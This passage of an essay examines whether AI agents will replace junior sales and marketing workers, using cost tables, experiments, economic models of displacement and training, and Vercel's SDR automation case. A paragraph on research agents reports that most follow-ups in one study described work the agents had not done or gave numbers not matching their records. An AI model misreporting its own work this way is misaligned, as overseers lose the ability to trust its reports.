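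The same reasoning applies to sales meetings. The table compares an SDR with an AI agent that sends 2,000 cold emails a month. All the inputs in the table are assumptions, chosen to show how the calculation works.

| Per month | Human SDR | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and overheads, or software and contact data | $7,200 | $1,500 |
| Checking the work | $300 (4 hours of a manager's time at $75) | $2,250 (1.5 minutes per email, or 50 hours at $45) |
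| Meetings booked | 14 | 10 |
| Badly qualified meetings | 2 | 2 |
| Senior sellers' time lost on those, at $100 each | $200 | $200 |
| Allowance for serious mistakes | $100 | $300 |
| Total cost | $7,800 | $4,250 |
| Useful meetings | 12 | 8 |
| **Cost per useful meeting** | **$650** | **$531** |

A vendor would probably advertise $150 per meeting, which is the cost of the software and data divided by ten bookings. Including the cost of checking and errors, each meeting the agent books costs $531, only 18% less than one booked by the SDR.

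The result is very sensitive to quality. If four of the agent's ten meetings were badly qualified instead of two, each useful meeting would cost $742, more than one booked by the SDR. If telling prospects about the AI cut bookings by 80%, as it cut purchases in the 2019 experiment, the cost would exceed $2,500. It would fall to about $278 if a manager trusted the agent enough to check only one email in ten.

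Checking also takes time. To match the SDR's twelve useful meetings, the agent would have to send 50% more emails, and someone would spend 75 hours a month reading them. That is nearly half of a 160-hour working month, so on these assumptions a firm that replaced two SDRs with AI agents would still need about one person to check the emails. Better models could reduce the checking considerably, but only once managers have enough evidence to stop reading every message.

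### Why a good test result may not last

Test data is cleaner than the data in a real office. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the context. A real customer database might have two entries for one firm, a contact who has left the company and a note that reads "call after the merger". An experienced SDR knows what the note means or whom to ask.

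Tests are also short. GDPval scores are best for tasks that take a person under two hours and fall as the tasks get longer. The Remote Labor Index shows no such decline, so the length of a task isn't a reliable guide to whether AI can do it. In sales, delayed consequences matter more than task length. Each of Ju and Aral's ad campaigns ran for two days, long enough to count clicks but not to see whether people tire of the ads. Choi and colleagues found the later missed payments only because they followed borrowers for a year. A one-month trial of an AI sales agent would miss sales lost the next year because prospects had blocked the company's emails.

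The novelty of AI can distort test results in either direction. Customers who have never talked to a machine may be put off at first and get used to it later. AI-written emails may do well while few competitors send them and stop working once everyone does. Ju and Aral found that the AI teams' ad texts resembled one another more than the human teams' did. One firm can tolerate that, but if a whole industry uses similar models, its ads and emails may come to sound alike, and a test with a single advertiser won't detect that.

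Researchers often count clicks because sales are too rare to compare reliably. If one in fifty of the people who clicked on Ju and Aral's ads had bought something, the two kinds of team would have made about 150 sales between them. One kind would have had to sell about a third more than the other for chance to be an unlikely explanation of the difference. But people also click on ads without intending to buy, and an ad that promises too much may get more clicks and fewer buyers.

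A sales manager has the same problem with even smaller numbers. If one in five useful meetings leads to a sale, the meetings in the table would produce about 29 sales in a year for the SDR and about 19 for the AI agent, a gap that could still easily be due to chance.

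## Weighing the objection that AI has made no independent breakthroughs

Some sceptics think tests like these are beside the point. In their view, AI can't take over people's jobs because it has never discovered anything on its own. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Language models only recombine material from their training data.
2. They have absorbed more knowledge than any person, yet they have discovered nothing on their own.
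3. So they lack an ability that people have and that workers need.
4. AI therefore can't replace workers, including junior ones in marketing and sales.

The argument fails if AI has made discoveries after all. It also fails if junior workers don't need the missing ability.

### Where the argument comes from

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a well-known version of this objection when he asked a guest why models that had memorised nearly all human knowledge hadn't made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel said that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a cure. The economist Tyler Cowen reposted the question in *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025). Cowen had joked in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections and nobody had asked them. By February 2025 he was less sure, and Patel still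 hadn't heard a good answer.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, offered an explanation in his 2025 essay *The Einstein AI Model*. In his view, mastering the game of Go is impressive but inventing it is harder, and the scientific equivalent of inventing it is asking original questions (Fortune, 2025). Wolf called current models "yes-men on servers" because they agree with everything and rarely challenge an assumption.

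Patel and Wolf were both talking about science. Their argument is relevant to marketing jobs because of forecasts like Altman's 95% remark, which was about AGI that could make scientific breakthroughs on its own. Altman said that such AGI would be enough to do the work, but not that it would be necessary, so the lack of breakthroughs doesn't show that the jobs are safe for now.

Some prominent sceptics about job losses have arguments that don't depend on whether AI has made independent breakthroughs. In a June 2026 essay quoted by Willison (2026), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI won't replace software engineers. They reject the idea that job losses follow automatically once AI reaches some level of capability.

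### What AI discovered in 2026

Patel's question was fair when he asked it, but the claim behind it is now false. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude's proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about what computers can calculate efficiently using only addition and multiplication. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (Naru News, 2026) explains that the two formulas differ only in their plus and minus signs for larger tables too. There is a quick way to compute the determinant, but Claude proved that there is none for the permanent, because the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

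According to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), OpenAI released its own proof about four hours later. On 2 December, Anthropic released Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every transformation of a certain kind on a space with infinitely many dimensions must map some smaller part of that space into itself. Claude constructed a transformation of this kind that does not.

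The table shows who did what for Claude's two results and for a new algorithm that finds a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the points in a network with the lowest total weight.

| Result | Who posed the problem | Who found the main idea | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| VP ≠ VNP (Anthropic's proof) | Leslie Valiant, in 1979 | Claude | Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof |
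| Invariant subspace problem | Mathematicians, decades ago | Claude | Anthropic's researchers and three checking programs |
| Minimum spanning trees | Computer scientists, decades ago | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | The paper's three human authors |

AI was independent in all three cases in that it found the main idea itself. For VP ≠ VNP, Claude also wrote the 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean code, while Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*. Anthropic's researchers had a larger part in the invariant subspace result, since they read and confirmed the argument, which also passed all three checking programs in Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026). The people who published the spanning tree algorithm checked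 the work and made it simpler and clearer, but they say that its main ideas came from AI "with minimal human intellectual intervention", as quoted by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

However, people came up with the questions. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) describes another example, a conjecture about quantum computing that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009 and AI proved in November. The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859, and according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), a person, Levent Alpöge, got Anthropic's models to prove a general form of it. So Wolf's complaint that AI doesn't ask original questions still holds, even though Patel's doesn't.

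The claim that models only recombine old material looks weak too. Both VP ≠ VNP proofs end with diagonalization, which Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book", but the steps leading up to it are new and difficult. Tom Gur, a researcher at Cambridge, thought the work went far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques, as 张 reports. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent years trying to prove. Moshkovitz found the paper horribly written but said the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", according to Aaronson (2026). If all this still counts as recombination, then recombination is enough to make discoveries.

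### Why the conclusion wouldn't follow anyway

Junior marketing and sales jobs wouldn't be safe even if AI had discovered nothing, because hardly any of the work requires discoveries. A sales development representative, for example, usually gets the target market and the script from a manager. In the 2019 sales experiment, chatbots that had made no discoveries sold four times as much as inexperienced workers.

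AI's success in mathematics also doesn't establish that it can do these jobs. GPT-6.2 Astra supplied the main ideas for the spanning tree algorithm, yet it was among the six models that failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee. An SDR's work depends on what is in the customer database and what the senior seller will accept, whereas a proof depends on definitions that anyone can look up.

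Sceptics can still repair the argument by naming something that junior workers need and AI lacks. They can do this in at least three ways, and marketing teams could test all of them.

### Success may depend on having a checkable answer

AI may do so well in mathematics because a computer can check a proof. A model can try thousands of approaches, the proof checker Lean can reject the ones that don't work, and developers can use the results to train the next model. No program can check whether a marketing coordinator's campaign plan suits a maker of hospital beds. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones.

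Much of their evidence comes from an experiment all three helped run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent did all the engineering without help, but its papers scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. It had tested its ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings.

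Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Opus 4.8 is also no longer among the best models. But a repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, and other researchers have had similar results. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a test in which nine agents each wrote 15 follow-ups to scientific papers, using research directions and conditions set by scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 follow-ups met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that didn't match its own records.

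The lack of a checkable answer can't explain every failure, though. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to find a new training technique as good as one that researchers had recently discovered. The agents could run experiments and measure the results, but their best attempt achieved only 15% of the human technique's gain. OpenAI's figures on its own research, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), are mixed. Agents finish 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, but they fail three-quarters of the complex coding tasks involved in running models, even though code can usually be tested.

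AI has also improved quickly at some work that no program can grade reliably, such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Those projects came with clear briefs, so AI's progress may depend more on whether a task is open-ended than on whether it is hard to check.

Marketing falls somewhere in between, because results are measurable but often arrive slowly. In the earlier cost example, an AI agent sent 2,000 cold emails a month and booked ten meetings, a rate of 0.5%. Suppose the firm wants to know whether a new version of the email would raise the rate to 0.6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, it would need to send this many emails of each version:

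n ≈ 15.7 × p(1 − p) / d² = 15.7 × 0.0055 × 0.9945 / 0.001² ≈ 86,000

Here p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them. A customer sending 2,000 emails a month would need about seven years to test both versions. A software vendor that pooled results from a thousand such customers could do it in three days. Writing cold emails could therefore become a checkable task for the vendor long before any single customer could tell which version works better.

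A marketing team could test this version of the argument by copying Kirgis and colleagues' design. It could give an agent the brief for a campaign the firm has planned but not yet launched, then ask experienced managers to grade the agent's plan and a junior marketer's without knowing which is which. The argument would gain support if agents kept getting better at emails and ads while managers kept rejecting their plans, but it would count strongly against the argument if the agents' plans did as well as the juniors'. Even if the argument holds, managers may be better protected than juniors, since junior coordinators mostly carry out other people's plans.

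### AI's ideas may be good but too alike

A well-written sales email can still fail if the prospect has already received five like it. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, about 300 people wrote very short stories, some of them using ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more creative and better written, and the least creative writers gained the most. But the AI-assisted stories were more similar to one another than the stories people wrote alone.

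Using models from several companies may not help much. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The 1,250 answers fell mainly into two groups, the larger comparing time to a river and the smaller comparing it to a weaver.

Newer agents that work in large groups seem to have a related problem. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week project in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. The agents were good at finding mistakes when they could run the code, but had few new ideas. About two-thirds of them ran on Claude models, which may have made them more alike than agents running on a wider mix of models.

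Sameness in AI writing matters less for junior jobs than it might seem. Many SDRs send emails from a template that their manager wrote, so ten SDRs may already sound like one person. An AI agent that adapts each email to its recipient could even add variety. In Ju and Aral's advertising experiment, the AI teams' texts were more alike, but people clicked on their ads about as often as on the other teams' ads. A firm that needs fresh ideas can hire one good copywriter to supply them and use AI to produce the many versions that juniors used to write.

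Firms in one industry could test the argument by continuing to send both human-written and AI-written emails, assigned at random, as AI use spreads among their competitors. If replies to the AI emails fell much faster, especially where most competitors used AI, sameness would be a handicap. The evidence would be stronger if firms then went back to hiring people to write. The argument would fail if both kinds of email kept getting similar numbers of replies, or if the difference disappeared once each firm gave the AI its own customer interviews. A fall in replies to both kinds would only show that people are tired of cold emails.

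### A worker has to notice what nobody asked about

Wolf's point about original questions also applies to ordinary office work. A marketing coordinator scheduling an email may notice that the product in it sold out that morning. An SDR may hear from three prospects in a week that a competitor has cut its prices, and tell the product team. Nobody asked them to look for these things, but a manager would be annoyed if they kept quiet.

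Kirgis and colleagues found that their agents were poor at this kind of judgment. The agents left more than half of their budget for using the model unspent, although they could see how much remained and had been told to spend it. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. AI reviewers rejected their drafts in dozens of rounds of revision, often for the same faults that human graders later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They struggled to act on problems even after a reviewer had pointed them out, although acting on a known problem is easier than spotting one unprompted.

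There is some evidence on the other side. In the first laboratory of the project that Maier describes, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims a total of 32 times before publication, though no rule required it. Those agents noticed errors in their own studies, but it is harder to notice that a campaign no longer makes sense because the product has sold out, since the email itself contains no error.

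It also takes a sense of what is normal, which is mostly tacit knowledge that people pick up on the job. A new coordinator doesn't have it either, and may well miss the sold-out product in the first month. Firms can turn part of this knowledge into instructions. Once somebody has caught the sold-out product, the manager can tell the AI agent to check stock before every send. As the list of checks grows, the agent needs less judgment of its own, although no list will cover a problem the firm has never had.

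A firm could measure this fairly cheaply by hiding perhaps twenty faults in a copy of its marketing accounts, such as a discontinued product, a link to last year's event and a customer who appears in both the "new prospects" and "existing clients" lists. It would then give AI agents and junior marketers the same routine work, without mentioning the faults, and count how many each group reported. It would also need to count false alarms, because a manager who gets two hundred warnings a day will stop reading them. If the juniors reported far more faults, the firm would have a good reason to keep somebody in the job. If the agents reported as many as the juniors, with no more false alarms, the argument would fail for faults of this kind.

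## Working out whether cheaper tasks mean fewer jobs

An AI agent that writes good cold emails makes selling cheaper. A firm could use it to get by with fewer SDRs or to contact customers it used to ignore. Exposure scores and test results can't show which will happen, because they measure what AI can do, not how much sales outreach firms want.

### Tasks lost and tasks gained

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe production as a list of tasks, each of which a firm gives to people or to machines. When a machine takes over a task, workers lose it (the displacement effect). But the machine also lowers costs, so the firm can sell more and needs more people for the tasks that machines can't do (the productivity effect). Technology can also create new tasks that people do better than machines (the reinstatement effect). Demand for labor rises or falls depending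 on the balance of these three effects. They measure that demand by the total wage bill, which can rise without any new jobs if pay goes up.

Suppose an AI agent takes over a sales team's cold emails, follow-ups and notes, which fill 30% of the hours in the earlier SDR example. Cheaper outreach makes smaller customers worth pursuing, but people have to phone those customers, check the agent's messages and correct its contact data. If the extra calls and checking take less time than the writing did, the firm needs fewer people. The new work also may not go to juniors, since a manager might prefer an experienced seller for the checking.

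The productivity effect is proportional to the cost saving, so the worst technology for workers is one that replaces them but saves little money. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this kind of technology "so-so" and give automated customer service as an example. It replaced staff but was generally poor, so it probably saved firms little. Junior workers are especially at risk from so-so technologies because their low pay means that replacing them saves less.

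New tasks have made up for lost ones in some periods but not others. In the US between 1947 and 1987, lost tasks reduced demand for labor by 0.48% a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, lost tasks reduced demand by 0.70% a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35%. These estimates come from changes in labor's share of each industry's income, so they may include effects unrelated to automation.

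### How much more selling would firms buy?

A simple formula shows when cheaper work leads to more jobs. Suppose AI multiplies the number of meetings each SDR books by a, while pay stays the same and is the only cost. Each meeting then costs 1/a as much. Demand elasticity, e, is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. If e is constant, firms buy a^e times as many meetings. Each SDR books a times as many, so headcount changes by the factor

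a^e / a = a^(e−1)

The table shows what happens to a team of ten if AI doubles each SDR's output (a = 2).

| Demand elasticity (e) | Meetings bought | SDRs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as many | 7.1 |
| 1 | 2 times as many | 10 |
| 2 | 4 times as many | 20 |

Headcount falls if e is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Better AI makes either change larger. If each SDR's output rose fivefold, a team of ten would shrink to four or five people at e = 0.5 and grow to fifty at e = 2.

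The formula gives too optimistic a result when firms also have to pay for software and data. In the earlier cost example, the AI agent made a useful meeting 18% cheaper, but cut the human time for twelve meetings from a 160-hour month to 75 hours of checking. To keep total hours the same, the 18% price cut would have to more than double the number of meetings firms buy. That would take an elasticity of nearly 4, so on those assumptions the agent is a so-so technology. If the agent needed no checking, extra demand wouldn't create any SDR work.

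Good estimates of e for booked meetings are hard to find, but e is probably low at first, because a senior seller who can hold 40 meetings a month has no use for 80. Over a few years, the firm can hire more senior sellers, and businesses that could never afford an SDR can start buying meetings. The number of possible customers still limits how many meetings a company can use. A company that sells scheduling software to hospitals may run out of hospitals fairly soon, while one that sells bookkeeping software to small shops has far more possible customers. So e could easily be below 1 for the first company and above 1 for the second.

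Demand for advertising copy may be more elastic, because a firm can use another version for another group of customers. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes an online retail experiment in which AI-written marketing messages got about 3% more clicks. Sales rose 1.6%, which was too small a change to distinguish from chance. A large retailer might pay for thousands of versions to get 3% more clicks, but a small one wouldn't hire a copywriter for that gain.

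Even if demand for copy is elastic, demand for copywriters isn't guaranteed. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four web pages that a crawler could reach in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. Publishers evidently want plenty of cheap text, but a page that takes someone five minutes to produce supports very little employment.

### More emails to the same buyers

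Outreach differs from most products because sellers compete for buyers' limited attention. One firm that doubles its emails may book nearly twice as many meetings, but if every firm doubles its emails, buyers have no more time to read them. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) models a similar problem on content platforms, where people who publish AI content ignore the extra searching it causes for everyone else.

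Suppose buyers accept 1,000 meetings a month however many emails they get, and sellers share these meetings in proportion to the emails they send. If AI halves the cost of an email, every seller has a reason to send more. In the standard economic model of such contests, they end up sending twice as many. The reply rate halves, so each seller books the same number of meetings and spends the same amount as before. If all that money goes to SDRs' pay, the number of SDRs doesn't change. But if the extra emails come from software, the same budget pays for more software and fewer SDRs.

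Job applicants face a similar contest. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) examines 5 million cover letters for more than 100,000 jobs in internet marketing and PHP programming. Applicants who got access to an AI writing tool tailored their letters more closely to the job, and there are signs that this helped them get callbacks. But if every applicant used the tool, the number of jobs would stay the same.

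It is surprisingly hard to tell whether reply rates to cold emails are falling. The figures come from companies that sell outreach software or services, and they disagree enormously:

| Source | Emails | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter | 11 million, sent in 2024 | 4.1% |
| Instantly | "Billions" of interactions, 2025 | 3.43% |
| Belkins, as reported by Bernstein | 7.5 million, sent in 2025 | Just under 0.5% |

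Hunter's *The State of Cold Email* (2025) and Instantly cover different senders, so the gap between their figures doesn't show a decline. Instantly reports that reply rates stayed stable as volume grew, which would be evidence against congestion, but it sells the software that sends the emails. *Cold email response rates in 2026* (Bernstein, 2026) reports 34,393 replies to 7,530,489 emails for the sales agency Belkins. That rate is far below what Belkins used to publish, but the agency's own study, *What are B2B cold email response rates?* (Lee, 2026), attributes the drop to a change of method.

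According to Boomerang, another vendor, some firms that used to divide replies by the number of people who opened an email now divide by the number of emails sent. That change can turn a 4% reply rate into 0.4% even if buyers behave the same way. Different definitions don't explain the whole gap between vendors, because Instantly also divides by emails sent and still gets a rate more than seven times Belkins'. To measure congestion properly, researchers would need data on the same senders and the same kinds of buyers over several years, with the reply rate defined the same way throughout.

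Email providers can limit congestion by blocking senders. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* sets stricter rules for anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. These senders should keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%, or 15 complaints per 5,000 emails. Google stepped up enforcement in November 2025 and may reject messages that break its rules.

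However, these rules hardly affect most SDRs. They don't cover mail sent to Google Workspace accounts, the business version of Gmail, and the agent in the cost example sends only 2,000 emails a month. Google also counts messages by the sender's main web domain, so a firm can stay under the threshold by using several domains. Instantly advises customers to spread their emails across domains, although it warns that large companies' filters block many bulk senders. If email becomes too crowded, firms may go back to phone calls, which would help human SDRs until AI callers make the phone too crowded as well.

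### Why juniors may be hit first

Much junior work relies on codified knowledge, which people can write down in manuals and procedures. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) contrasts this with tacit knowledge, which people learn by working alongside experts. An SDR's email template and list of qualifying questions are already written down, so a manager can give them to an AI agent on the first day. It is much harder to write down how a senior seller can tell that a polite customer has lost interest.

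AI can also change whom senior staff supervise. A senior seller who used to correct three juniors' emails could correct an AI agent's instead. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano describes a "supervision threshold", above which people know enough to catch AI's mistakes and can get far more done with it. People below the threshold have to compete with AI. Most new SDRs are in this group.

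Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, tested whether managers see juniors as replaceable because they are junior or because of the tasks they do. They surveyed 1,435 German firms between June and August 2026 and asked each to imagine a lasting need for more capacity. They randomly assigned 730 firms a version with standardized entry-level tasks, such as data maintenance, simple research and routine customer enquiries, and the other 705 a version with entry-level tasks that require judgment and knowledge of the context, such as individual recommendations and more complex enquiries. Managers rated how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring a junior, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

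The average was 3.2 for standardized tasks and 0.54 points lower for complex ones. So managers were lukewarm about replacing juniors even in simple work, and clearly more reluctant when the work was complex. Building prospect lists and answering routine enquiries resemble the standardized tasks, while asking a prospect about an unusual budget problem is closer to the complex ones. Managers rated the importance of having a person check AI's output at 4.3 out of 5 for simple tasks and slightly higher for complex ones.

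Before reading about the imaginary tasks, managers said how they expected AI to affect their own hiring over the next two years. Most expected no effect on hiring of either entry-level or experienced workers. About 31% expected to hire fewer entry-level workers and 5.5% expected to hire more. For experienced workers, the figures were 25% and 10%, which went against Rost and Stephany's prediction that AI would increase hiring of this group.

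Managers may not act on these intentions. Their answers also show whether they expect to hire more or fewer people, but not how many, so a few firms with large hiring plans could outweigh many making small cuts. Managers at firms whose revenue was falling, and who expected it to fall further, were more likely to expect AI to reduce junior hiring (42%, compared with 28.5% of those at firms with mixed or steady revenue). Some of them may be blaming AI for cuts they would make anyway.

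### Why juniors may keep their jobs

Rost and Stephany point out that some of the largest productivity gains from AI in earlier studies went to less experienced workers. If a new SDR with AI can write as well as someone with two years' experience, a firm might prefer the cheaper beginner. But it might also need fewer beginners to send the same number of emails, so the effect on jobs still depends on elasticity.

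The effect on a job also depends on which tasks remain. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, assume that each worker in an occupation has to do all the tasks that machines can't. If machines take over the easy tasks, the job becomes harder, fewer people qualify and pay rises. If machines take over the hard ones, more people can do the job and pay falls.

Computers had both effects in the US between 1980 and 2018. They took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks, whose remaining work involved more problem-solving. The number of accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay rose from about $13 to $18 after inflation. Inventory clerks lost their more skilled tasks to computers and were left with work such as counting and stocking shelves. Their number rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, and their hourly pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.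 Autor and Thompson find the same pattern across 303 occupations, although they concede that accounting clerks may also have lost jobs because firms needed a limited amount of accounting. Their model rules this out by assuming a demand elasticity above 1.

SDRs could resemble either kind of clerk. If writing and research are the easy parts of the job and phone calls are the hard part, AI would leave fewer, better-paid SDRs who are good on the phone. That would be bad for most graduates looking for a first job, even if average pay rose. If the writing is the hard part, firms could hire people with less education to make the calls, and employment might grow. Autor and Thompson count greeting customers as a task almost anyone can do, but a sales manager would probably say few beginners can keep a stranger on the phone.

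Tasks that depend on one another can also protect a job. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) takes its name from the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In its model, the qualities of a worker's tasks multiply, so one bad task spoils the result. Suppose an SDR does five linked tasks, each at 90% quality. The overall quality is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If AI takes over one task at 80% quality and nothing else changes, overall quality drops to 52%. But if the SDR uses the freed time to raise the other four tasks to 97%, it rises to 71%. The firm then gains even though the AI is worse than the SDR at the task it took over, and the SDR becomes more valuable.

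For this reason, Gans and Goldfarb argue that exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks are linked. But automation can also come suddenly, because a firm may find it worthwhile to automate several tasks together even when automating any one of them alone is not. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* supports this with evidence that AI tends to take over runs of neighboring steps, and that jobs use less AI when the steps it suits are scattered. Outreach is a sequence of list-building, research, a first email and follow-ups, so one AI agent could take over all of it. Phone calls and qualifying questions would remain, but a senior seller could do those, so they protect an SDR's job only as long as they stay part of it.

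### Why firms may train too few juniors

Juniors often do routine work in exchange for training. A firm hires a sales development representative who doesn't know much yet, gets a year or two of booked meetings and ends up with a possible account executive. Garicano and Rayo argue in *Training in the Age of AI* that AI threatens this exchange when it does the routine work. In their model, whether the exchange survives depends on how much more a fully trained worker produces than a beginner who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the trained worker produces more than about 2.718 (Euler's number) times as much, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as before AI.

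For example, suppose a trained account executive produces $30,000 of value a month and a beginner who barely outperforms AI produces $8,000. The ratio is 3.75, so training is safe. If AI improves until a beginner has to produce $12,000 to beat it, the ratio falls to 2.5 and the guarantee no longer holds. But if AI also helps the account executive produce $36,000, the ratio is 3 and training is safe again. AI can raise both what beginners must know and what experts can achieve, which Rayo calls "a race between the two" in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026).

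Even when training is profitable for firms as a group, it may not be for each firm. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that rivals can hire away people with general skills once another firm has trained them. Silicon Continent argues that AI makes this problem worse by removing the junior work that used to cover the cost of training.

The meeting costs from the earlier example show how this could happen. An SDR costs $7,800 a month and books twelve useful meetings, which the AI agent could supply for about $6,375. Keeping the SDR therefore costs an extra $1,425 a month, or $25,650 over 18 months of training. Suppose an account executive trained this way is then worth $40,000, after salary, to whichever firm employs them. If half of them leave for a rival, the firm that trained them can expect only $20,000 per person, which is less than the training cost, so it won't train them. Firms as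 a group would still gain $14,350 from each person trained.

Juniors could in theory make up the difference by accepting lower pay, but they have rent to cover and can't borrow against their future sales skills. In Ide's model, wages can't fall below zero, so beginners can't pay the best experts enough to keep taking them on. When AI replaces some of their work, some beginners end up learning from worse experts, and good practices spread more slowly. For example, a top seller who once trained three SDRs might keep one, while the other two find work at firms with weaker sellers. This can happen even if the number of junior jobs stays the same, so employment figures might not show it at all.

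AI could have the opposite effect if it saved experts enough time on supervision to run more projects and train more beginners in total. Ide thinks early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, but it doesn't yet cover the affected workers' next jobs.

Firms could correct the problem by having trainees agree to work for lower pay for some time after their training, an option Kellogg Insight lists. In the example, this would work if it raised the firm's expected return by $5,650, but it would also tie young workers to one employer, perhaps a bad one. A government could pay the $5,650 instead. Singapore refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training, according to Silicon Continent, although such a scheme also pays for juniors whom firms would have hired anyway. Competitors could share the cost through an industry training program if they could stop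 firms from hiring its graduates without contributing.

Universities could take over part of the training, but they would struggle to teach how one company's customers make decisions. Firms have more reason to pay for that training themselves, since the knowledge is worth less to a rival. Training in general selling skills, such as handling objections and judging whether a prospect is serious, is most at risk because SDRs can take those skills to any employer.

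## Checking what firms did after adopting AI

In economic theory, firms can respond to cheaper outreach either by shrinking their sales teams or by selling more. Several early adopters of AI have said which they did. Most of them also sell AI or were about to sell shares, so their accounts need checking against company filings, job adverts and later reports.

### Five questions about a company's story

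1. How many people did the job before and after? The figures should cover the whole company, because one sales team can shrink while another grows.
2. What happened to the people? A transfer spares the current SDRs, but it can still leave fewer openings for next year's graduates.
3. Did sales hold up? Any firm can save money by doing less selling, and revenue is better evidence than the number of emails sent.
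4. Did the firm hire people again? Later headcounts are the best check. Job adverts are also useful, although one advert can stand for several hires or none.
5. Who gains from telling the story? A firm that sells AI agents benefits when its own agents look good.

Plans, such as a chief executive's headcount target for 2030 or a promise to double the sales team, should also be kept separate from actual job cuts and hires.

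### Vercel's ten SDRs

Vercel, which sells computing services to software developers, launched an AI agent in August 2025 to qualify inbound leads (people who had contacted the company themselves). SaaStr's *Vercel took a 10-person SDR team down to 1* gives chief operating officer Jeanne DeWitt Grosser's account of the project. An engineer spent days watching Vercel's best SDR and turned each step, such as looking up the prospect's website and customer record, into a software workflow. The SDR then corrected the agent's output for six weeks. By the end, the work that had taken ten people took one person in the US and about a fifth of another person's time for Europe and Asia-Pacific.

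Vercel says it moved the others to higher-value jobs. *Vercel's AI Sales Agent* (Tunguz, 2025) reports DeWitt Grosser's account that nine of the ten went to outbound sales, where they approach prospects who haven't contacted Vercel, and that the agent converted leads at the same rate as before. The drop from ten people to one was therefore in one task, not in Vercel's whole sales force. Vercel may still have hired fewer people from outside, if it would otherwise have recruited for those outbound jobs.

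Vercel was still looking for some juniors a year later, in September 2026. Its *Careers* page advertised for a business development representative, another name for an SDR, and at least nine kinds of account executive. But SDR quotas had risen by 30% after Vercel applied the same method to 30 other SDR workflows. If the SDRs met those quotas, Vercel needed about 23% fewer of them to book the same number of meetings (1 − 1/1.3).

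The savings look smaller once all the costs are counted. Computing for the agent costs about $5,000 a year, but maintaining it takes a fifth of an engineer's time, or another $40,000 if the engineer costs $200,000 a year. Vercel also recommends having someone read an agent's output for an hour or two a day. DeWitt Grosser puts the return at 32 times the cost, but that figure seems to count the ten salaries as savings even though Vercel kept paying most of them.

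Vercel has an incentive to tell this story because it sells the infrastructure that such agents run on. The details also change in the retelling: Ultrathink's *The shower idea that killed 18 jobs*, a newsletter from an AI services firm, describes the team shrinking from twenty people to two. Someone collecting examples could easily count the two versions as separate companies.

### Klarna's smaller workforce and partial reversal

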